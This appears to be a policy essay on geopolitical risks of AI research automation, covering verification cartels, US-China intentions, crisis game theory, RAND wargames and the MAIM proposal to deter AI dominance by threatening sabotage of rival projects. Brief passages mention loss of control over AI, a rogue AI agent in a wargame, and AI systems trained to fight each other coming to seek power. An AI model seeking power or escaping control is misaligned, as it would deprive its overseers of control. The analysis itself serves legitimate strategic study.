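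Applying the theory to research automation is therefore an argument by analogy, though a fairly strong one. When an agent finds a better way to train models, the result is not yet civilian or military, and it may improve every later model. An inspector would be trying to determine the purpose of work that may not have one yet. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, considers this kind of ambiguity more dangerous than the finished technology.

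### Could an AI cartel draw the line?

The history of rockets suggests that governments can create a visible difference where the technology itself has none. Vaynman and Volpe propose doing this for AI through a cartel of leading states and companies, a small group that would agree on rules to make military AI recognisable. Members might put cryptographic marks in their military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and require them to reach decisions in ways that people can follow. Auditors would check for these features, and countries outside the cartel would have to adopt them to buy advanced military AI.

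States would gain because visible forces deter better than hidden ones and give rivals less reason to suspect deception. Companies would want government contracts and fear being shut out of markets. Vaynman and Volpe cite the American chemical industry as a precedent. It supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when being excluded could have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel would do little about research automation, because its rules apply when AI enters a weapon and the acceleration happens earlier. If a company's agents double the pace of its research, there may be no military system to mark. A mark can show that a system is military, but its absence can't show that a system is civilian, because a cheat would leave it off.

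Audits would have to detect cheating, but auditors would need access to research that developers want to keep secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment and would be unlikely to disclose more to Chinese inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe also make assumptions that exclude a large hidden acceleration, the case in which states would most need the cartel. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and they expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because private companies lead the field. In a footnote to their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, they add that members must be unable to keep an advantage secret for long or to gain much from it, or the temptation to cheat would be too strong for anyone to join. A large hidden acceleration would break both conditions, so the cartel is least likely to survive in that case.

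Reliable marks could still give a rival a later warning by helping it see whether armed forces had adopted the results of the faster research. The warning might be short, because Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time needed to convert some civilian systems to military use from months to hours. Members could also keep military research on separate computers with separate staff. That would make military research easier to see, but civilian laboratories would still produce the better models it depends on.

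### What the United States and China seem to want

If governments can learn so little from equipment, they have to judge intentions. In the disarmament talks between the world wars, the French foreign minister said this was the only way to tell defensive arms from aggressive ones.

American statements give Beijing reason to worry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". But American policy is less consistent than this language suggests. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and has allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. They see this as a sign that the government has not fully committed to a race.

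They also find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the story because it helps them argue against regulation.

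On the other side, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison calls AI central to the fiercest great-power rivalry in history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe. These arguments concern the stakes and what America should do, and neither establishes what Beijing is planning. Rendall and colleagues cite more direct counter-evidence, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

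Some of the disagreement is about what "race" means. An article mentioned in the RAND collection identifies five separate AI races between the two countries. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That is an ambition to lead, but China could achieve it without building superintelligence.

The public evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence is stronger than the evidence that it is. However, Rendall and colleagues rely on English-language journalism and commentary rather than Chinese government documents, and they say explicitly that they are describing China's public behaviour, which would look the same if China had a secret programme. American officials who already suspect such a programme will find little in this evidence to change their minds. Chinese officials arguably have better grounds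 for suspicion, since they can read American promises of dominance and Anthropic's reports that its research is speeding up.

Intentions can also change faster than weapons. Jervis stresses that leaders content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

Not every rivalry is based on a misunderstanding. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If the United States and China have incompatible goals, a reliable way to tell defensive AI from offensive AI would remove their mistaken fears but confirm the justified ones.

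## Crises in which a rival seems close to runaway self-improvement

Two states that both prefer peace may still fight if each thinks the other is about to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether this could happen even between rational governments. He wrote the paper for RAND, an American research organisation that now runs wargames about AI.

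His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In the version of the paper in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) found that between two calculating players, fear of the other side's fear either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. A small suspicion on each side does not grow as each considers the other's fear. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it had no good reason to, for example by mistake. With the payoffs he chose, a side does better to strike first once the other's chance of doing this is above one half. If the chance is 20% on each side, both can see that neither has enough reason to strike, so both wait. If it is 80% on one side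 and 20% on the other, the side facing the 80% risk attacks, and its opponent foresees this and attacks too.

Fear spirals when people become gradually more likely to attack as danger grows. A nervous householder becomes slightly more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more nervous and more likely to shoot too. A cabinet of calm people can behave the same way if its members have different thresholds for attacking, because each rise in danger wins a few more votes for attack. Schelling also describes how a government with an imperfect warning system will accept more false alarms when it fears attack, to avoid missing a real one. This gives its opponent more reason to fear an accidental attack.

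### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to wait or strike without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented. They are for one state, and its rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −50 |
| **State strikes** | −20 | −40 |

If the state thinks its rival will strike with probability s, its average payoff is −50s from waiting and −20 − 20s from striking, so striking is better once s is above two thirds. A rule from Schelling gives the same answer. Striking a rival that would have waited lowers the payoff by 20, while waiting for a rival that strikes lowers it by 10 (from −40 to −50). The first mistake is twice as large, so striking is better only if the rival is more than twice as likely to strike as to wait.

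Suppose instead that waiting while the rival strikes means a loss of 100, perhaps because losing its data centres would leave the state permanently behind. If the rival strikes, waiting is then worse than striking by 60 rather than 10, so striking is the better choice once s is above one quarter.

With either number, the game has two stable outcomes. If both states wait, neither gains by striking alone, because it would get −20 instead of 0. If both strike, neither gains by waiting alone, because it would get −50 or −100 instead of −40. Both governments prefer that both wait, but which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

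A crisis can push leaders to strike first by raising their estimate of the chance of being attacked, or by lowering the threshold above which they would strike. A leader who sees a 40% chance of attack will wait if the threshold is two thirds. If that leader then learns that the country's data centres are much easier to destroy than anyone had thought, the threshold may fall to one quarter, and the leader would strike at the same 40%. A rival that hears the same news can work this out, which gives it a reason to strike as well.

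Going back to waiting is harder, since each side has to believe the other is standing down too. Schelling argues that a state may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its opponent, or even by paying for the opponent's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault, and says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

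A state can also make itself harder to hurt, which *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends for the American AI industry. If a state that waited while its rival struck lost only 40, the same as when both strike, striking first would not be worthwhile, however much the state feared an attack.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a bleaker result by modeling the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would grow fastest if they cooperated. Mutual waiting is therefore unstable. The invented game above would have the same structure if striking a peaceful rival gained 10 instead of losing 20, so the two models differ mainly over whether an unprovoked attack benefits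 the attacker. That is more plausible for a cheap, untraced cyber operation than for a missile strike.

### What a suspected loop adds

In the game so far, a state that waits and is not attacked today is no worse off tomorrow. But a government that thinks its rival is close to runaway self-improvement will expect its position to get worse even if nobody attacks.

Suppose that the state loses 100 if both sides wait and the rival is in a runaway loop, that it still loses 50 if it waits while the rival strikes, and that a strike would always stop the loop. If the state sees a 10% chance of a loop, it should strike once it thinks an attack by the rival is more than 50% likely, down from 67% when there is no chance of a loop. At a 15% chance of a loop, that threshold falls to 33%. Above 20%, striking is the better choice even if the state is certain that its rival will not attack.

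That last case is a preventive attack. A rival with no loop and no wish to fight anyone may still realise that the other government puts the chance of a loop above 20%. It should then expect a strike, and would lose less by striking as well than by holding back. Its obvious targets would be the cyber units or missiles that threaten its data centres. Both sides would then have reason to strike, one preventively and the other pre-emptively, even if there was never a loop.

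Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects governments to feel this pressure strongly. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the time left before a "point of no return" could be very short, or could look very short to a worried government. The superpowers had years to work out nuclear deterrence and build contacts between their armed forces, whereas he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He compares this to the private sector, where companies do overtake each other that quickly, but that is weaker evidence about military power, which takes longer to build.

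Governments also have no agreed sign that a runaway loop has begun. Radar can detect a missile launch, but AI research speeds up gradually, and Anthropic has admitted noticing a significant acceleration in its own work only afterward. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says misunderstandings are likely because governments are reacting to expectations about the future. One government might think a runaway loop is years away, while another, looking at the same evidence, thinks it is a month away.

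A self-improvement loop may also be worth attacking only before a certain date. At first it might depend on a few data centres and researchers. Later the developer may have copied the models to other sites and used them to strengthen its network defences. A state that expects this has to attack early, when the evidence is weakest. It can't be sure it is acting in time, and a late strike would anger a stronger rival without stopping it.

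### From first report to decision

In a hypothetical crisis, Chinese intelligence learns that an American developer has called off a model release and moved most of its computing power from customers to internal research. This could be innocent, since developers sometimes delay releases for safety reasons. Analysts in Beijing put the chance of runaway self-improvement at 15%. Some think China has a month to respond, and others think it has two years.

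China's leader asks what could stop the self-improvement loop. The cyber forces have a hidden way into the developer's network, but they expect a software update to close it in three weeks. The leader now has a deadline that depends entirely on China's access to the network, not on how fast the American models are improving.

Beijing starts with steps it considers defensive. It orders Chinese AI companies to copy their models to secure sites, puts its cyber forces on alert, and uses the hidden access to look for more evidence. American security staff notice the intrusion but can't tell whether it is spying or sabotage, because both involve breaking into a network in much the same way. In *Red Kraken*, the Washington think tank CSIS's wargame about cyberattacks on American ports, this kind of doubt helps the attacker. Senior officials lose time working out whether Beijing is sending a signal,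 preparing for war or already attacking.

Washington tells the developer to cut its outside network connections and posts guards at its data centres. Both are sensible responses to a break-in, but to Beijing they look like signs that Washington has found something worth guarding, and the analysts raise their estimate from 15% to 25%. In the game above, the higher estimate would be enough to justify a strike.

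American officials have three main choices, and they may not know whether there is a loop either:

- **Hurry.** The developer could try to finish before Beijing acts. If Beijing finds out, it will bring its own deadline forward.
- **Disclose.** If the speed-up is modest, the developer's records might show this, but Chinese analysts would need time to check them and would wonder what was missing. If there really is a loop, the records would confirm it.
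- **Stop.** This removes Beijing's reason to attack only if Beijing can see that the work has stopped. It would also cost the developer its lead over American competitors.

American officials could also talk to Beijing. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the two countries' leaders met in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI. The officials could at least explain the guards by phone, but Beijing would expect Washington to deny having a self-improvement loop whether or not it had one.

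The Chinese leader has to decide before the software update. Schelling points out that a quick decision in a crisis can depend on who is present, which studies are ready and how forcefully each adviser argues. If the head of the cyber forces dominates the meeting, the leader may hear mainly about the access that China is about to lose. Another adviser might ask whether the cyber forces could find a new way in next month. If they could, the deadline matters much less than it seemed to.

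### Why the leader may hide more or speed up

A state that is ahead and fears an attack has good reasons to do things that make its rival more suspicious. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists hiding AI facilities as one way to avert an attack, because a rival is less likely to attack if it doubts it would succeed.

In the invented game, hiding can deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. As with the limited strike considered earlier, halving an attack's chance of success doubles the threshold for attacking, from 20% to 40% for a rival that does not fear an attack itself. But hiding also looks suspicious and could raise the rival's estimate. The leading state is still safe if the estimate rises from 15% to 30%, while a rise to 45% would provoke a strike that would not otherwise have been worthwhile.

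Speeding up has a similar appeal because it shortens the period in which a rival might attack. Suppose the leading state faces a 5% chance of attack each month until it finishes, and none afterwards. If it needs a year, it has a 46% chance of being attacked. If it can finish in six months, the chance is only 26%. But if the rival notices the rush and the monthly chance doubles to 10%, the chance over six months rises to 47%. The leading state is then no safer from attack and has had half as long to check that its AI is safe.

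In a publication with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster route to AGI could make war less likely by shortening the period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities. She assumes, however, that the main governments can follow progress through published evaluations, computing power use and similar signs. Her argument therefore supports moving quickly in the open but gives little support to a secret rush. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He lists loss of control over an AI system among the crises that fierce competition makes more likely.

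Fear of attack would add to rival states' existing incentive to accelerate AI development. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarises a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which two countries accelerate as long as both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. They have reason to cooperate only if both come to think the risks outweigh the benefits, and even then they would need ways to verify that the other was keeping its word.

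### What players do in wargames

No government has faced a crisis like the one described above, so researchers have turned to games. The closest to this subject is Breakwater, which a RAND team has developed and begun to play. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) starts from the possibility that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry. The attacker could be trying to secure a lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first, and could use military force, cyberattacks or anything else outside normal peacetime practice.

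The team designed Breakwater to explore when competitors would take such preventive action, what makes the contest more or less stable, and how players' beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks they will take. RAND presents its conclusions from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so readers can use them to decide what to look for in a crisis but not to estimate how likely an attack would be.

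Another set of RAND exercises, Infinite Potential, provides more direct evidence about deadlines. Girven reports that the team ran 52 games in a year, based on nine crisis scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is 13 or 14 players per game. In the Two Moonshots scenario, players had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that the recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had. Players who believed that AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Bypassing those procedures might also remove a chance to question a weak intelligence report.

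In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players acting as the president's senior security advisers faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. RAND ran the scenario four times with different players. Players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which a Chinese influence campaign grew into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. In the invented crisis, American officials would have had the same trouble with the intruder in the developer's network.

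The longest record comes from the game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. It reports that AI races had destabilising effects and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Repeating the game makes it less likely that these patterns came from a few unusual groups of players, but it does not correct for the influence of the rules, which reflect the same designers' view of how AI and states behave.

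All of these games rest on invented premises, which limits what anyone can learn from them. If players are told that an AGI exists, they never have to decide whether to believe it, although that may be the hardest decision in a real crisis. In the three Infinite Potential scenarios described here, players also advised or acted for the American government, so their choices are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. No one dies if a player makes the wrong choice, and the share of games that ended in an attack should not be treated as the probability of a real one. Girven says that the Infinite Potential games are meant to help governments prepare and are not predictions.

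Games are better at showing how people reason under pressure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of their value lies in how and why players reach a decision, especially when a game is played only once or twice, so the discussion afterwards is essential. A useful test would give two groups the same ambiguous intelligence about a rival's hidden acceleration, but tell one that it has three weeks to act and the other that it has a year. If the group with three weeks attacked more often, its members could explain whether they attacked because of the evidence or only because of the deadline.

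## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposal to use the threat of attack by rivals to deter states from seeking AI dominance. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much to gain from making one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

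### Why a rival would not stand by

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state is on course to be the only one with superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project. The state could use the system to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have reason to act before finding out which it will be.

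A state's promises would do little to reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to MAIM's critics, that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. They think even allies would be alarmed, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger its allies too.

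Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They ask readers to imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress in a year, and a six-month lead would then be worth five years at the old pace. This is also a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that any state would gain a decisive advantage when China is only about six months behind the United States.

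A recursion resembles runaway self-improvement, but the definition depends on whether people still take part in the research, not on how fast it goes. By that definition, Anthropic had not started one by August 2026, since it rated none of its research as fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing how governments would behave anyway, and that MAIM already exists because rivals can sabotage each other's projects. Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell whether this was a prediction or a recommendation, and a commenter on their article who defended the proposal agreed that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter distinguished two claims: that states can cripple a threatening AI project and have good reason to, and that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. Hendrycks and colleagues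 do advocate preparing for attacks. They want governments to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that they are less likely to resort to missiles.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that run from mild to severe. A government begins with espionage, to find out what its rival is building. If it sees a threat, it can turn to covert sabotage, which makes a project go wrong without revealing that anyone interfered. The next steps are cyberattacks that the rival will notice and then physical strikes on data centres, although they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. The most severe response is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

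According to *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step shows the target how worried the attacker is.

The lower rungs are poorly suited to sending that message. Covert sabotage works best if the target blames a software fault, but then the target receives no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage deters by itself. That is reasonable for the general risk, but a government can't signal its alarm with an attack that the target mistakes for a fault.

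Their argument that sabotage is possible at all is more convincing. As of September 2025, they point out, frontier AI needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories was lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors were spending on research.

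### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that vulnerability alone could produce a series of panicked attacks, so they propose several measures to prevent them. Governments would declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that a rival would not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people and be less likely to provoke a massive response.

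Governments would also need ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for the public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine the work on site and report only whether it broke the rules. If that worked, it would ease the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, because the inspecting state would not learn its rival's other secrets. But both states would have to trust the inspecting system, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is speculative.

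MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise against protecting AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient.

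This advice is awkward for companies, which have ordinary reasons to protect their models from criminals and spies. Better network security would also keep out a government trying to sabotage a recursion, so a rival might see it as preparation to seek dominance.

### MAIM and mutual assured destruction

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two work quite differently:

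| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What each side threatens** | The other's cities and people | At first, only the other's AI projects |
| **When it acts** | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **How the threat deters** | By punishment: the attacker suffers more than it gains | Mainly by prevention: the project fails |
| **What has to stay vulnerable** | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
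| **What each side has to know** | That an attack has happened and who launched it | How close the rival is to a dangerous advance, and that the rival would act on such knowledge |

The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is timing. Under MAD, a government carries out its threat only after its rival has done something unmistakable, whereas under MAIM it acts on a forecast, because it would be too late to act once superintelligence existed. A mistaken forecast could therefore lead a government to attack a state that was doing nothing dangerous. This makes MAIM closer to preventive attack than to pre-emption, the term Hendrycks and Khoja use.

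Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM lacks them or has them only doubtfully:

- a clear red line
- visible attacks
- attackers that the victim can identify
- forces that can retaliate after a first strike
- retaliation that almost always succeeds
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of the situation

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so a state need not survive an attack and strike back, or identify an attacker before acting. They are right, and this removes two of the seven objections. The other five remain in some form, because a government still has to detect a dangerous project in time and disable it. The commenter who defended the proposal accepted that limited visibility and uncertain sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD.

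### Where the red line would be

MIRI, a nonprofit, favours deterrence that would prevent advanced AI development altogether. It sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line: a state can't reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rival can monitor whether the line has been crossed, and both sides know where it is. The deterring state must also seem able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target's leaders must respond to incentives. MIRI sees the red line as MAIM's main weakness.

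A recursion is a late threshold for sabotage because once AI systems can run a research programme without people, a developer might put them to work on it at very short notice. MIRI compares this with the "breakout" problem, in which a state can move from a permitted activity to a dangerous one before anyone responds. The state could also approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. An earlier threshold would be hard to set because a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict how good a new model will be at either.

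Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts similarly enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour.

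The reply about ambiguity is only partly convincing. A government can be vague about how large a blackout would provoke it because everyone will notice a large one. But there may be no equally noticeable event when AI takes over research. At Anthropic, for example, AI has come to lead about a quarter of the research without any of it being fully autonomous. A laboratory could automate nearly everything, keep a few people to approve decisions, and truthfully say that it had not begun a recursion, though its rival might reasonably see little difference.

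Whether a rival has time to respond depends on when it finds out. If recursive self-improvement takes six months to produce superintelligence and the rival discovers it after four, the rival has two months to check the evidence, choose a response and carry it out. If the process takes two years, the same four-month delay leaves twenty months. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can reliably observe each other's progress.

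Inspections might help, but MIRI argues that relying on them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections, yet a government needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with what spies can find out and develop into a system of checks. This is plausible, and it avoids the circularity if the spying is good enough. The early years would be the most dangerous, though, because governments would be making threats when their information was worst.

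MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power, both of which are easier to monitor than research. But states would then give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines, saying that better transparency would let states commit to them if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

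### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch training closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good version after an attack. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment. The attack succeeded but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress at a slower pace.

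A limited strike might also start a larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to take that seriously, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even riskier. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States would then have little reason to believe their threat of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes a similar objection and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead.

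A leading state could exploit this weakness. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthen its data centres and make its progress harder to follow. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. The commenter on their article agreed that a state could undermine MAIM this way, though with destabilising effects.

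Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If a rival seemed close to superintelligence, a frightened government might attack even if no one had proposed a doctrine. They suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Declared escalation ladders and regular talks would at least give governments other steps to take before that point.

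Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack, but this doesn't show that MAIM reduces the danger. A declared escalation ladder might reassure a government that a small cyberattack was not the beginning of a war. It might also make the discovery of a foreign spy more alarming, because espionage is the bottom rung and the victim would know what could come next. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't explain what would stop a nuclear-armed target from retaliating.

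Their essay compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is a poor guide to a strike on the United States or China. The example is also a warning, because less than six months after the essay appeared, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, and Iran was hitting targets around the Gulf.

### Why a threatened state might carry on

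Even a believable threat of sabotage may not change a state's behaviour. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that stops its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose through sabotage. Stopping makes that loss certain, while carrying on leaves some chance of success.

Some invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and that continuing the project costs 5. If stopping leaves the state with nothing, it will continue unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed, because a 5% chance of gaining 100 is worth exactly what the project costs. If sabotage works 80% of the time, continuing is worth 15 on average after costs, so the rival would have to add a punishment at least that large. MIRI expects the need for extra punishment to push governments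 towards attacks on non-AI targets, which are more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to part of this. They don't want to stop all AI development. The threat applies to especially risky routes such as a recursion, and a state that avoids those routes can keep developing AI in other ways. Suppose that this safer work is worth 30. The state now has something to lose, which changes the result considerably:

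| What the state has if it holds back | What successful sabotage destroys | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole programme | 95% |
| Ordinary AI worth 30 | The whole programme | 65% |
| Ordinary AI worth 30 | Only the recursion | about 93% |

MAIM is therefore most likely to work when a state that shows restraint keeps a valuable AI industry that it would put at risk by starting a recursion. The rival also has to recognise that restraint, because the state has no reason to hold back if the rival would attack its ordinary programme anyway.

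The last row shows a tension in the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid damaging ordinary AI services, which would limit harm. But a state that expects to keep its ordinary industry after a failed recursion risks very little by trying one. A threat of indiscriminate sabotage would deter more effectively, but carrying it out would also be more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter a determined state, because protecting a project from sabotage takes resources away from research. They add that if the state ignores repeated warnings and refuses inspections, its rivals can infer that it is probably seeking dominance. The point about resources is sound, but the inference about motives is weaker, because a state that expected sabotage would strengthen its defences even if its intentions were peaceful.

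Researchers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, call threats to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description fits a bid for dominance better, and that governments could come to regard such a bid as an act of war. Governments may do so, but Wildeford and Delaney note that people currently see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A government that struck first would have to justify the attack while people still held those attitudes, and its evidence might be too secret to publish.

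### How long it could last

Another problem is that sabotage mainly threatens large, expensive facilities, which AI development may not always need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving even if nobody could finish a frontier project. They conclude that deterrence might slow AI development for a while but could hardly stop it permanently.

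Suppose, for illustration, that each year better methods halve the number of chips a project needs. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, few enough to spread among ordinary buildings. If AI research acceleration doubled the pace of these improvements, the same reduction would take two and a half years. A government relying on MAIM would not know how quickly its deterrent was weakening unless it knew how fast its rival's research was advancing.

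Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much harder to hack, partly because developers can use AI systems to find and fix software flaws. Physical attacks would remain possible for longer, so a government might have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. If it attacked, it could hit the wrong data centre, particularly if its rival had begun to hide the most advanced work.

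Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, which answers the objection that it can't last. They hope it would hold "for some years", until states could move to a system that relied more on checks. The value of the delay would depend on how governments used it. Researchers would have more time to make AI systems safe, and diplomats more time to negotiate. But years of mutual sabotage could leave the two governments less willing to negotiate.

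Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that rivals might train AI systems to fight each other, which could encourage those systems to seek power. They don't know whether this risk would outweigh the benefit of extra time for safety research, since states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. They also don't know whether deterrence or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They leave open whether governments should adopt MAIM, but think cooperation is a safer choice.

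### Data centres in the Iran war

During the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies.

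Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres support the claim that such sites are easy targets. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the buildings are hard to hide and that their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. The drones caused structural damage and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm.

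Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline. Later attacks may have caused some of the outage. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran said in July it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

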